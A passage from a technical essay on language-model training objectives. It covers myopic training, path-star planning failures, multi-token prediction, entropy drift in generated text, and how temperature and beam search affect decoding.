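The log loss in the table fell further than it did under ordinary fine-tuning, even though ordinary fine-tuning minimises log loss directly. Jelassi and colleagues added a small log-loss term to their objective, which explains part of the difference, but without that term the coding model still reached about 0.25, compared with 0.289 under ordinary fine-tuning. For an ideal model, no method could achieve a lower log loss than minimising it directly, so the advantage must come from how limited models learn in limited training. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that their loss approximates the log loss on whole continuations when the model is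 close to the real distribution.

The method is slower per step than ordinary fine-tuning, and it was tested only on models of up to 7 billion parameters with continuations of a few tokens. But it separates two things that the 2022 discussion conflated. The model trains on its own text, and early tokens get credit for what follows, as in RLHF. With rich enough features, however, the best probability for B in the two-token language is 0.4.

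## Models that do not reach the optimum

The argument's third premise is that the model reaches the lowest possible expected loss in every context that can occur, which no trained language model does. Some models are too small to do all the computation that good predictions need, and a model that is large enough can still fail to learn the right method. For such models, greedy and lookahead prediction can differ even without steering.

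### One bit for two predictions

A transformer uses the numbers it computes at each position for both the next prediction and later ones. If those numbers can hold only part of the useful information, improving one prediction can make another worse.

Suppose a context contains two independent facts, each true half the time. If the first is true, the next token is A with probability 0.72 and B with probability 0.28. If it is false, the probabilities swap. The second fact determines the token after that, which is c if the fact is true and d if it is false. A small model reads the context once, stores a single bit about it and bases both predictions on that bit.

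| What the model stores | Loss on the next token | Loss on the later token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact | 0.593 | 0.693 | 1.286 |
| Second fact | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both facts (needs two bits) | 0.593 | 0 | 0.593 |

Storing the first fact lowers the loss on the next token by 0.10 nats, and storing the second lowers the loss on the later token by 0.69 nats. If only the next token's loss adjusted the stored bit, the model would learn to store the first fact. Ordinary training adds up the losses at all positions, so it favours storing the second fact, even though this makes the next-token prediction somewhat less accurate.

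This is consistent with the earlier result that greedy and lookahead objectives are identical under the log loss, even for a limited model. That result compares two ways of scoring a whole text, and both give the totals in the table. The difference here is which losses adjust a particular piece of computation. In ordinary next-token training, every later loss adjusts it, so next-token training is already a kind of lookahead training for shared computation.

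The model that stores the second fact gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. These are the true frequencies when the first fact is unknown, so this is the best prediction the stored bit allows. A variant of the example tests for steering. In it, c always follows B, so the second fact matters only after A, and the text after B is easier to predict. Knowing the second fact still reduces the loss by 0.35 nats on average, so the model still stores it, and the best probability for B is still 0.5. Raising that probability to 0.6 would add 0.02 nats to the loss on the first token without reducing the loss on the second, because it wouldn't make B follow the context more often.

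The trade-off affects only what the model computes and stores, because teacher forcing does not feed the model's predictions into later positions. The trade-off disappears if the model has room for both facts.

### Cutting off the signal from later tokens

Researchers can estimate how much trained models prepare for later tokens by removing the training signal that rewards this preparation. Transformers use attention to read results from earlier positions, and the loss at a later position normally adjusts the computations that produced those results. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained models without these adjustments and called the procedure myopic training. A myopic model still reads earlier results, but the loss at each position adjusts only the computation at that position.

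Let ℓⱼ be the expected loss at position j and θᵢ the parameters that the model uses at position i. Ordinary training follows the gradients of ℓⱼ with respect to θᵢ for every j ≥ i, while myopic training follows only the gradient for j = i. A real transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so in practice myopic training treats the results from earlier positions as constants.

Wu and colleagues use myopic training to test two explanations for why a model's internal states contain information that helps with later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because later positions will need it, even if it doesn't help with the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the information that best predicts the next token also happens to be useful later. Myopic training prevents pre-caching but still allows breadcrumbs. The myopia gap is the extra loss of the best myopic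 model compared with the best ordinary one.

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task that rewards preparation. At position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch. If the switch is off, the correct output is xₙ. If it is on, which happens with probability p, the correct output is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

A two-layer model can compute each sine when its number arrives and add up ten of them later. If it computes no sines until the switch is on, a single layer has to compute all ten at once, which is much harder. The table gives each model's loss divided by p. Always predicting zero would give a value of 1.26.

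| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models did little better than always answering zero. The ordinary models learned to compute the sines in advance, even at p = 0.01, where there is a 90% chance that no later output uses a given sine. Linear probes also detected sin(10xₙ) in the first layer's results at position n, although the output there doesn't depend on it. A linear probe can't compute a sine from xₙ by itself, so the model must have computed it.

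### Small gaps in ordinary text

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on 4.6 million passages of at most 64 tokens.

| Model | Log loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading earlier results from a frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats. The myopic model gets 1.93 nats of that reduction, or 94%, from breadcrumbs alone, which leaves a myopia gap of 0.12 nats.

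The third row comes closer to measuring how much next-token accuracy a model gives up to prepare for later tokens. In that row, a new model takes its earlier results from a frozen ordinary model and devotes all its own computation to the next token. Its loss is only 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's. If that estimate is right, GPT-2 gives up very little accuracy. But the table has only one figure for each model, and chance differences between training runs could account for some of this small gap.

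The effect also depends on position in the text. On a long sample of book text, the myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where there is little to read from earlier positions, but fell behind as the passage got longer.

Wu and colleagues then took existing Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and continued training them in both ways. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards, and they concluded that pre-caching becomes more important with scale. Some of the growth may have occurred because these models had already been through ordinary training. The myopic versions had to replace any computation that relied on pre-caching, and the larger ones may have had more to replace. Earlier informal experiments on models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters found the same trend, but the experimenters published no figures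 and warned that the work was preliminary.

### Why the gap varies

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) later reported a much larger gap in tiny transformers trained on simple children's stories that GPT-4 had written. The average loss was 3.29 nats with myopic training and 2.53 nats with ordinary training, a gap of 0.76 nats.

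So the gap doesn't depend on size alone. The two groups used different texts and seem to have blocked the training signal in different places. Before attention uses a result from an earlier position, the model multiplies it by two sets of weights. In Wu and colleagues' method, later losses still train those weights. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the signal after the multiplication, which would keep later losses from training the weights and make breadcrumbs harder to use. This difference could explain part of the larger gap.

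Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on myopic and ordinarily trained models, so the myopic models don't seem to have lacked simple grammar. The exception among the features Rofin and colleagues studied was a token's position in the original story, before they cut it into shorter passages. Pre-caching began to affect that feature partway through ordinary training.

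They also describe how a model can acquire information that doesn't help with the next token, without losing accuracy. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, a computation it learns for one position also runs at positions where it is useless. They call this circuit sharing. Finding information about later tokens inside a model is therefore weak evidence that computing it reduced the model's next-token accuracy.

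Rofin and colleagues used the board game Othello to measure these influences separately. They trained a transformer to predict legal moves and tested how well it represented each square of the board. Some squares affect which moves are legal next, and others matter only later, if at all. They then repeated the training run and estimated how much each part of the training signal contributed to the representation of each square. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, in arbitrary units.

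| Part of the training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the next token | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Losses on later tokens (pre-caching) | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared weights | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For the squares that don't affect the next move, the next token's contribution is indistinguishable from zero. Pre-caching helps the model represent these squares, but shared weights seem to help more. The model still represents them less well than the others, and the difference grows in deeper layers.

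Retraining a large language model in this way would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues studied the finished version of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features with an unusually high or low ratio between the two effects were often related to code or formal structure. They also trained a linear layer to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. Features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less to this layer than the others.

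Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis. It suggests that being able to read later tokens from a model's internal state differs from pre-caching. But the evidence is a correlation in one model, and a linear layer can miss information that later positions extract in more complicated ways.

A large myopia gap wouldn't be evidence of steering either. The model with one bit of storage has a gap of 0.59 nats because a myopic version would store the first fact. Neither version favours tokens with easier continuations.

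### The path-star task

Losses on later tokens encourage a model to prepare for them only while those tokens are still hard to predict. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a task in which a model quickly learns to predict the later tokens without preparing, and then fails to learn the one token that requires preparation.

The task uses a graph in the shape of a star. Several arms lead outwards from a start node, and one of them ends at a goal. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and the model has to write out the arm that joins them. A small version looks like this:

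- Connections: 9→28, 7→12, 31→5, 7→40, 12→31, 40→9
- Start: 7
- Goal: 28
- Answer: 7, 40, 9, 28

The only real choice comes after 7, which connects to both 12 and 40. Working backwards from the goal, 28, makes the choice easy, because 28 follows 9, 9 follows 40, and 40 follows 7.

Teacher forcing makes this backward search hard to learn:

1. When the model predicts 9, the context already contains 40 from the correct answer. The model only has to find the connection that begins with 40.
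2. The same lookup predicts 28 from 9, so the model soon gets every token after 40 right.
3. The loss on those tokens falls almost to zero, and they stop providing a useful training signal.
4. The model must now learn the whole backward search from its errors on a single token, 40.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a Clever Hans cheat because the model uses the revealed parts of the answer as cues. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

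The last step is hard because a partly correct search does not lower the loss. Suppose the search takes five operations and the model could learn any of ten candidates for each, which makes 100,000 combinations. If one operation is wrong, the search usually ends at an arbitrary node, so a combination with four correct operations does no better than one with none, and the loss does not show which operation to change. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the arms. Bachmann and Nagarajan present this as an informal argument that depends on assumptions about how models search for a method.

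### Results with hidden and reversed answers

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on sets of 200,000 random graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. Two were transformers, a small one trained from scratch and the larger GPT-2 Large, which was pretrained on ordinary text. The third, Mamba, has a different architecture. With standard training, all three did about as well as picking an arm at random.

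They then changed the training in two ways. One version replaced the answer's tokens in the context with a meaningless symbol, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. The other kept teacher forcing but reversed the answer, so the model wrote the path from the goal back to the start. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large produced the whole path correctly. The number of nodes includes the start.

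| Graph | Random arm | Standard training | Hidden answer | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes per path | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes per path | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes per path | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes per path | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes per path | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

To confirm that the models had learned the lookup, Bachmann and Nagarajan put a random neighbour of the start node into the answer and let them continue. On graphs with up to ten arms, all three models followed that neighbour's arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

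The first node after the start is hard to learn by itself, even without the lookup. When GPT-2 Large was trained to predict only that node, with the rest of the path removed, its accuracy was still 50.2% with two arms and 10.4% with ten. This suggests that the lookup does not pull a model away from a solution it would otherwise find. The lookup does harm because the model uses it to predict the later nodes, which could otherwise have helped it learn the first.

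Hiding the answer restores that help. The node just before the goal is then the easiest to find, and once the model can find that node, it can work out the one before it. In one experiment with GPT-2 Large, accuracy rose first on the later nodes and then on the earlier ones, which is consistent with this explanation. But the method often failed. The small transformer learned only the easiest graphs, and Mamba learned none.

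Each graph has a single correct answer, so a model can predict the nodes separately without losing anything. In the two-token language, however, predictions that don't depend on earlier tokens would produce impossible texts such as Ac. So hiding the answer can't replace next-token training in general.

The reversed version is still next-token prediction, but in a different order. An ideal model would have the same log loss on the whole path in either order, but reversal can raise these models' accuracy from chance to almost perfect. However, Papadopoulos and colleagues, whose 2024 work Bachmann and Nagarajan cite, found that reversal makes models worse at predicting natural language.

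### What the path-star failure shows about the loss

The path-star results fit Blondel and colleagues' view that planning failures come from not reaching the minimum of the loss. On a graph with two arms, a forecaster who gives each arm equal probability has a loss of 0.69 nats on the first node, and one who finds the correct arm has a loss of zero. The objective rewards the right answer, but training doesn't find a general method for producing it.

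Except in the hardest setting, the models fitted the training answers almost perfectly, presumably by memorising the difficult first nodes. Their loss was therefore low on the training graphs but high on new graphs from the same source. The third premise concerns the expected loss, which includes the loss on those new graphs.

Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that a sufficiently capable next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts, but they argue that this doesn't show training will produce such a predictor. They seem right, and this is also why better decoding doesn't solve the problem. A program that checks a model's output and backtracks can correct occasional errors, but in their path-finding task the model's probabilities for the first node don't favour the correct arm.

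All the arms are equally long and equally easy to follow, so steering towards predictable text wouldn't favour any of them and doesn't explain the failure.

It is unclear how far the result extends beyond the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test models larger than GPT-2 Large, and they list several conditions under which a model could learn the first node after all:

- Earlier training has already taught it to find paths one step at a time.
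- It starts out inclined to repeat one operation at every step, which leaves far fewer combinations to search.
- The arms are very short.
- The graphs are small enough, relative to the training data, for the model to memorise their arrangements.

A model could also write the path backwards before answering, which would make each step of the search an easy next-token prediction, as in the reversed version. Bachmann and Nagarajan note other theoretical work finding that some otherwise unlearnable problems become learnable when the training text shows the intermediate steps first. Their result therefore applies most directly to models that answer immediately, and less to models that write out their reasoning.

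They suspect that similar shortcuts affect stories. If a friend's betrayal early in a story turns out to be part of a secret plan, the author had to invent the plan before writing the betrayal. A model in training can predict the later explanation from the earlier events in its context, and so may never learn that the author planned the explanation first. It would then write arbitrary twists and improvise reasons for them. They acknowledge that this conjecture would be hard to test. They found a milder effect in three-digit addition, where models learned from fewer examples when the answer was hidden, and from fewer still when its digits were reversed.

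### When the right probabilities are too hard to compute

All three path-star models could represent the backward search, because they learned it when the answer was reversed. But for some distributions, no model of practical size can compute the right next-token probabilities, however well it is trained.

To see how this can happen, consider texts that state a logical formula and then give a value, true or false, to each of its variables. Suppose every set of values that satisfies the formula is equally likely, and all others are impossible. One such formula is

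(a or b or c) and (not a or b).

A program can easily score a complete text by substituting the values and checking the result. The probability of the first value is harder to find. If a is true, b must be true and c can be either, which makes two solutions. If a is false, b or c must be true, which makes three. So a is true with probability 2/5.

Every valid text has a score of 0, so the soft value is the logarithm of the number of valid continuations, which is ln 2 after "true" and ln 3 after "false". With three variables, a model can count the solutions directly. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of values, and no known method counts the solutions efficiently for every formula. Most computer scientists believe none exists.

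According to Bachmann and Nagarajan's summary, a 2021 theoretical paper by Lin and colleagues shows that for some formal languages, the time or parameters needed to compute certain next tokens may grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. In such cases, an accurate next-token predictor can't be compact, even though a model that scores whole texts can be.

The best next-token predictor is therefore guaranteed to match the best whole-text model only if both can be as large as necessary. If both must be small, the whole-text model may have a much lower loss. This advantage is limited to scoring texts, because writing one that satisfies the formula still requires finding a solution.

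These are worst cases, and they don't show that such tokens are common in ordinary language. But when a writer solves a puzzle before stating the answer, a next-token predictor has a similar problem, because it has to find the answer with the computation available before the answer appears.

### Adding targets from further ahead

If a model fails because it stops learning from the later tokens, developers can train it on harder predictions about the future. One way is multi-token prediction with separate output heads. These heads don't receive the real tokens in between, so in the path-star task they couldn't look up each node from the one before it, and the model's internal state has to contain information about the later nodes.

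The extra targets do not change the ideal next-token predictions. A model with unlimited capacity could store everything that every head needs, and the next-token head's best output would still be the true distribution. The extra targets can help only by changing what a limited model stores or how easily training finds a good method.

Lookahead prediction can also do harm, as a change to the one-bit example shows. Suppose the first fact still lowers the next-token loss by 0.10 nats, but the later token is now almost predictable from the tokens just before it, so the second fact lowers the ordinary training loss by only 0.05 nats. For a head that must predict the later token without those tokens, the second fact would lower the loss by 0.69 nats.

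| Stored fact | Gain in ordinary training | Gain from the extra head | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Ordinary training stores the first fact, and training with the extra head stores the second. Storing the second fact instead of the first raises the ordinary next-token loss by 0.05 nats. The higher loss on real text may be worthwhile if the second fact is part of a plan that the model would otherwise never learn. In this example, training with the extra head would still store the first fact if the head's weight were below about 0.07.

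The heads also take up capacity. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compares ordinary next-token training with two versions of multi-token prediction and with predicting the order of upcoming tokens. The models had roughly 340 million, 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smallest trained on 52 billion tokens and the others on 104 billion. To keep parameter counts about equal, the researchers removed three layers from the shared part of a model that predicted four tokens.

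Predicting the order of tokens gave the best overall results on most of the tasks at all three model sizes. Multi-token prediction was also competitive in the smaller models. The order of tokens is easier to predict than the exact token at each future position, so it may suit a model with little spare capacity. These comparisons use task scores, so they don't show which method gives the most accurate next-token probabilities.

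Other approaches, such as Ahn and colleagues' joint prediction, keep the earlier tokens available but restrict how the model can use them. Hiding the answer altogether is the most drastic version. In the path-star experiments, GPT-2 Large trained this way got nothing right on graphs with 20 arms, or with 20 nodes per path, because the task had become too hard to learn even on the training graphs.

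Extra targets also seem to help with open-ended writing, where a good answer must be original as well as correct. Rofin and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nagarajan and others that links next-token training to a lack of creativity and finds that multi-token training reduces the problem. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured a modest effect on internal states, so such training may change a model's planning less than its results suggest.

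A model that scores higher after multi-token training may have learned a method that next-token training missed, or it may have moved capacity from easy tokens to the ones the test measures. Comparing its next-token log loss at each position with that of a model of the same size trained only on next-token prediction would help distinguish these explanations. If the model learned a new method, its loss should be lower where the text requires a plan, such as at the first node of a path, and no higher elsewhere. If it moved capacity, its loss should be higher on the easy tokens.

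## Generating text from next-token predictions

A next-token predictor can come very close to the optimum and still write text that differs noticeably from real text. Teacher forcing gives the model only real contexts during training, but during generation it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. The text also depends on whether the software samples from the model's probabilities as they are or first sharpens them to favour likely tokens. Sharpening can make greedy and lookahead methods give different results even when the model is perfect.

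### How small errors add up

By the chain rule for the KL divergence, errors on single tokens add up along a text. If the divergence averages 0.001 nats per token, a text of 1,000 tokens has a total of 1 nat. Pinsker's inequality turns this total into a limit on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

TV(q, p) ≤ √(KL(q ‖ p) / 2).

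For 1 nat, the limit is 0.71. The true maximum is slightly lower, but a property can still hold for 10% of real texts and 75% of those written by a model that is almost perfect on each token.

A simple case comes close to this limit. Suppose a model matches real text exactly, except that at each token it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to random tokens for the rest of the text. This raises its loss on real text by about 0.001 nats per token, because the model gives each real token 99.9% of its true probability. When the model writes its own text, 10% of texts have switched to random tokens after 100 tokens, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. Real text almost never contains the random tokens, so the loss depends very little on what the model does after them.

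In the 1990s, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer distinguished two standards of accuracy that apply here. A forecaster's beliefs merge weakly with the truth if her forecasts of the near future, such as the next outcome, become accurate over time, and strongly if her forecasts of the entire future do.

Forecasts can be accurate at each step and still be wrong about a long sequence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever, and from the second toss on, a forecaster gives heads on toss n a probability of 0.5 + 1/(2√n). This is 0.55 at toss 100 and 0.505 at toss 10,000, so her forecasts of single tosses get arbitrarily close to the true probability. But from toss n to toss 100n, the KL divergences between the true probabilities and her forecasts add up to about 2.3 nats, however large n is. Her forecasts imply a probability of about 0.96 that heads will outnumber tails over that stretch,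 when the true probability is one half. Similarly, a low loss per token is evidence that a language model predicts single tokens accurately, but writing a long text requires accuracy over the whole sequence.

### Entropy drift

An ideal model's own text is exactly as hard to predict as real text. In the two-token language, its expected log loss is 1.332 nats on both. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) were the first to test trained language models this way, in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. They compared each model's log loss on real text with the entropy of its predictions as it generated text. The table gives both as perplexities. Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss or entropy per word, and can be read as the number of equally likely choices for the next word. An LSTM is an older type of network than the transformer.

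| Model | Training text | Perplexity on real text | Perplexity of its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| Larger LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 |

The last column measures the entropy at the 700th word the model writes after a real opening, averaged over more than 500 texts. Braverman and colleagues used several New York Times articles as the real text for GPT-2 because OpenAI had not published its data. GPT-2's figure rises from 3.17 to 4.11 nats per word. The entropy was close to the log loss at the first word and climbed as the text got longer.

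A model that steered towards predictable text would have a lower loss on its own text than on real text. These four models drifted the other way and had a higher loss on their own text, so if they steered at all, accumulated errors outweighed the effect.

Braverman and colleagues also proved how bad the drift can be. If a model's KL divergence is ε nats per word, texts have T words and the vocabulary has M, then the entropy per word can differ from the log loss by at most

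√(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T),

after a tiny adjustment that keeps every probability above zero. For ε = 0.001, T = 1,000 and M = 50,000, the limit is 15.3 nats. Choosing words completely at random would give only 10.8, so the bound guarantees nothing. The derailing model, which is their example, shows that no much better bound is possible. If it started from GPT-2's 3.17 nats, its log loss would rise by 0.001, but its average entropy over 1,000 words would rise to about 6 nats.

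### Correcting the drift by looking ahead

One correction raises the model's probability p for each whole text to the power 1 + a, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The developer chooses the a that minimizes log loss on real text. At that minimum, the slope of the log loss with respect to a is zero. The slope is the average of ln p over the corrected model's texts minus its average over real texts, so the two averages are equal, and the corrected model's entropy therefore equals its log loss. This log loss is no higher than the original model's, because a = 0 gives the original model.

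Nobody can compute this correction, because rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. Braverman and colleagues therefore proposed a version that looks only one word ahead. For each candidate word, it computes the entropy of the model's prediction for the word after that, and lowers the candidate's probability if this entropy is high. A single number, again fitted to real text, sets how strong the adjustment is.

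Suppose a model of the two-token language gives A a probability of 0.7, when the true value is 0.6. The next prediction has an entropy of 1.099 nats after A and zero after B. Multiplying A's probability by exp(−1.099s) and rescaling gives the true value when s = 0.40, which is therefore the fitted strength. If the model already gives A 0.6, the fitted strength is zero. If it gives A 0.5, the fitted strength is negative, which favours A, the less predictable branch.

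A lookahead method can therefore lower the log loss of an imperfect model, which is consistent with the claim that greedy and lookahead prediction coincide at the optimum. The adjustment moves B's probability towards its true value, and its strength is determined by real text, although it resembles steering because it makes predictable continuations more likely.

For the first LSTM in the table, the correction lowered the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points. Braverman and colleagues did not report a corrected figure for GPT-2. They also proved a weaker result for the one-step version of the correction than for the whole-text version. The one-step version equalises the average one-step-ahead entropy in real contexts, which may not remove all of the drift in text the model generates.

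### Does drift disappear in larger models?

GPT-2 is several generations old, and larger models might not have the problem. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the measurement on 19 models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of an encyclopedia article, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued it up to a limit of 1,024 tokens. The calibration error is the model's average entropy per token minus its average log loss on real text.

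For the two kinds of prose, the error fell roughly in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger has only 11% less error. For code, the exponent was around −0.3, so the error halves with every tenfold increase in size.

Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to rare tokens. In their simplified setting, a model derails if it writes a token it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the ith most common token is proportional to 1/iˢ, the chance of writing such a token shrinks in proportion to m^(1/s − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. When s is close to 1, as in most prose, the chance barely shrinks, because more data keeps adding new rare tokens.

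| Text | s | Predicted exponent | Measured, Pythia and Llama 2 | Measured, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The theory gets the order right, but on only three datasets, and Cao and colleagues call for tests on more. They suspect that the newer families improve faster because developers used cleaner, less varied text in the last stage of training. Most of these developers haven't published the details, so the measurements can't separate the effect of size from that of training data.

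The same experiments suggest why the assistants people use don't usually drift into nonsense. Instruction tuning lowered the models' entropy, which fell below the log loss in the largest models, and raised the log loss on human text. Slightly sharpening the next-token probabilities had the same two effects. Both methods make long texts coherent by giving up some of the variety in human writing.

Cao and colleagues then prove that this sacrifice isn't necessary in principle. Their starting point is the whole-text correction with power 1 + a. Under that correction, the weight of a candidate token is its own probability raised to that power, times the sum of its continuations' probabilities raised to the same power. For small a, the logarithm of the sum is about −a times the entropy of the continuations. The candidate's score is therefore approximately

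(1 + a) ln p(token) − a × (entropy of everything that follows).

The one-step correction keeps only the first piece of that entropy. Cao and colleagues assume instead that a separate model can learn to predict all of it accurately. They work backwards from the last token, fitting a value of a for each position and then a new set of entropy predictors for the position before it. The resulting model's entropy matches its log loss, up to the predictors' errors, and its log loss is no higher than before. They call the procedure impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, and each predictor needs its own large collection of sampled texts.

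### When errors stay bounded

Training on one token at a time does not inevitably cause drift. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's decisions from recorded demonstrations. Language modelling is a special case, with human writers as the expert. Older analyses implied that the number of demonstrations needed could grow with the square of their length, because a small early mistake takes the system into situations that the expert never faced.

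They show that with the log loss this need not happen. Suppose training picks the best of N candidate models on n texts, and one of the candidates is exactly right. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the chosen model's texts and real ones is then at most

2 ln(N/δ) / n.

The squared Hellinger distance is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all texts. With a million candidates, 10,000 texts and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0037. The average of any score between 0 and 1, such as a grade for coherence, then differs by at most 0.061 between the model's texts and real ones.

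The length of the texts doesn't appear in the formula. This is compatible with the earlier calculation, which assumed a fixed error per token that added up with length. Here, longer texts contain more evidence, so the chosen model must be more accurate on each token. The argument requires the model to use the same parameters at every position, as transformers do. With separate parameters for each position, N would grow with length and so would the bound.

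The choice of loss matters too. For an expert who always makes the same decision in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove an error bound that is tighter than the standard bound for training that only counts wrong decisions. The improvement is a factor equal to the length of the task. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy performed as well or slightly better on longer tasks. Simple experiments with text from transformers gave mostly similar results, though less clear ones.

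The weak point is the assumption that one candidate model is exactly right. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where none is. It compares the trained model's squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution with the best candidate's. Under log loss, the ratio of the first to the second can grow in proportion to text length, and in the worst case it has no limit.

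A constructed example shows how the log loss can pick the wrong model. Suppose one text in 1,000 is in Latin, every text has 1,000 tokens, and there are two candidates:

- The first is perfect except that it writes and predicts random tokens in place of Latin, which costs 8 extra nats per Latin token.
- The second knows Latin but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of derailing at every token, in any language.

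The first candidate's extra loss averages 0.001 × 1,000 × 8 = 8 nats per text, and the second's is 1 nat, so training favors the second. Yet 63% of the second candidate's texts derail, while 0.1% of the first candidate's texts are bad. Doubling the length doubles both losses, so training still favors the second, even though 86% of its texts now derail.

Lookahead training with the log loss wouldn't help, because the loss on whole texts is the sum of the losses on their tokens. More generally, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that adds up losses on single tokens can pick a model whose error is worse than the best candidate's by a factor proportional to the length of the text. A known statistical method can keep this factor constant using the same training texts, but it requires an optimization that is impractical for real models. Under a standard assumption from cryptography,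 no efficient algorithm can remove almost all of the dependence on length, even for a very simple class of models. For texts with only two possible tokens, more computation can reduce the factor by any fixed multiple.

Real language models can't represent the distribution of human text exactly, so the second analysis applies to them. But that analysis describes worst cases and doesn't predict how much a particular model will drift.

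### Temperature

So far, the software has sampled tokens with the model's probabilities, but in practice it often sharpens those probabilities first. It does this by raising each next-token probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the more likely tokens.

Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that a low temperature does not favour likely texts in the same way, though people often assume it does. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the next-token probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. This turns 0.6 and 0.4 into a probability of 0.69 for A, while doing the same to the probabilities of the four whole texts gives B 0.57. An improper loss produced the same pair of forecasts earlier, but here the model is perfect and only the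 sampling has changed.

| Temperature | Power | Probability of B, sharpening each token | Probability of B, sharpening whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.308 | 0.571 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.165 | 0.842 |
| Close to 0 | Very large | 0 | 1 |

Sharpening each token adds up the probabilities of its continuations and then raises the total to a power, while sharpening whole texts raises each probability to the power first and then adds. A loses most of its weight under the second method, but B's weight is the same either way because B has only one continuation.

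Sharpening whole texts is therefore a form of steering, since B becomes more likely because what follows it is certain. As with the improper loss, the two methods agree if three equally likely tokens can also follow B. A tester who looked only at the finished text could mistake B's extra probability, which comes from the software, for a property of the model.

### Greedy decoding and beam search

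As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. In the two-token language, greedy decoding starts with A, so it misses the most probable text.

Beam search looks for more probable texts by keeping several unfinished ones at once. With a beam of two, it works as follows in the two-token language:

1. It keeps both first tokens, A (0.6) and B (0.4).
2. It extends each of them with every possible next token, which produces Ax, Ay and Az (0.2 each) and Bc (0.4).
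3. It keeps the two most probable results and finally returns Bc.

Real vocabularies are far larger than any beam, so the search can still drop the beginning of the most probable text.

The most probable text isn't always desirable. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne used an exact search to find a machine translation model's most probable output for each sentence. For more than half of the sentences, that output was an empty translation. Beam search had worked well partly because it failed to find the most probable output.

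Length explains much of this. If a model gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.5, the whole translation has a probability of about one in a million. An empty output with a probability of one in a thousand is more likely than that translation, although the good translations together may be far more likely than the empty output.

The most probable text can be unusual even when a model's probabilities are exactly right. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which almost never happens. Searching for the single best guess, which the linear score rewards, makes sense when a question has one right answer but suits stories and conversation less well.

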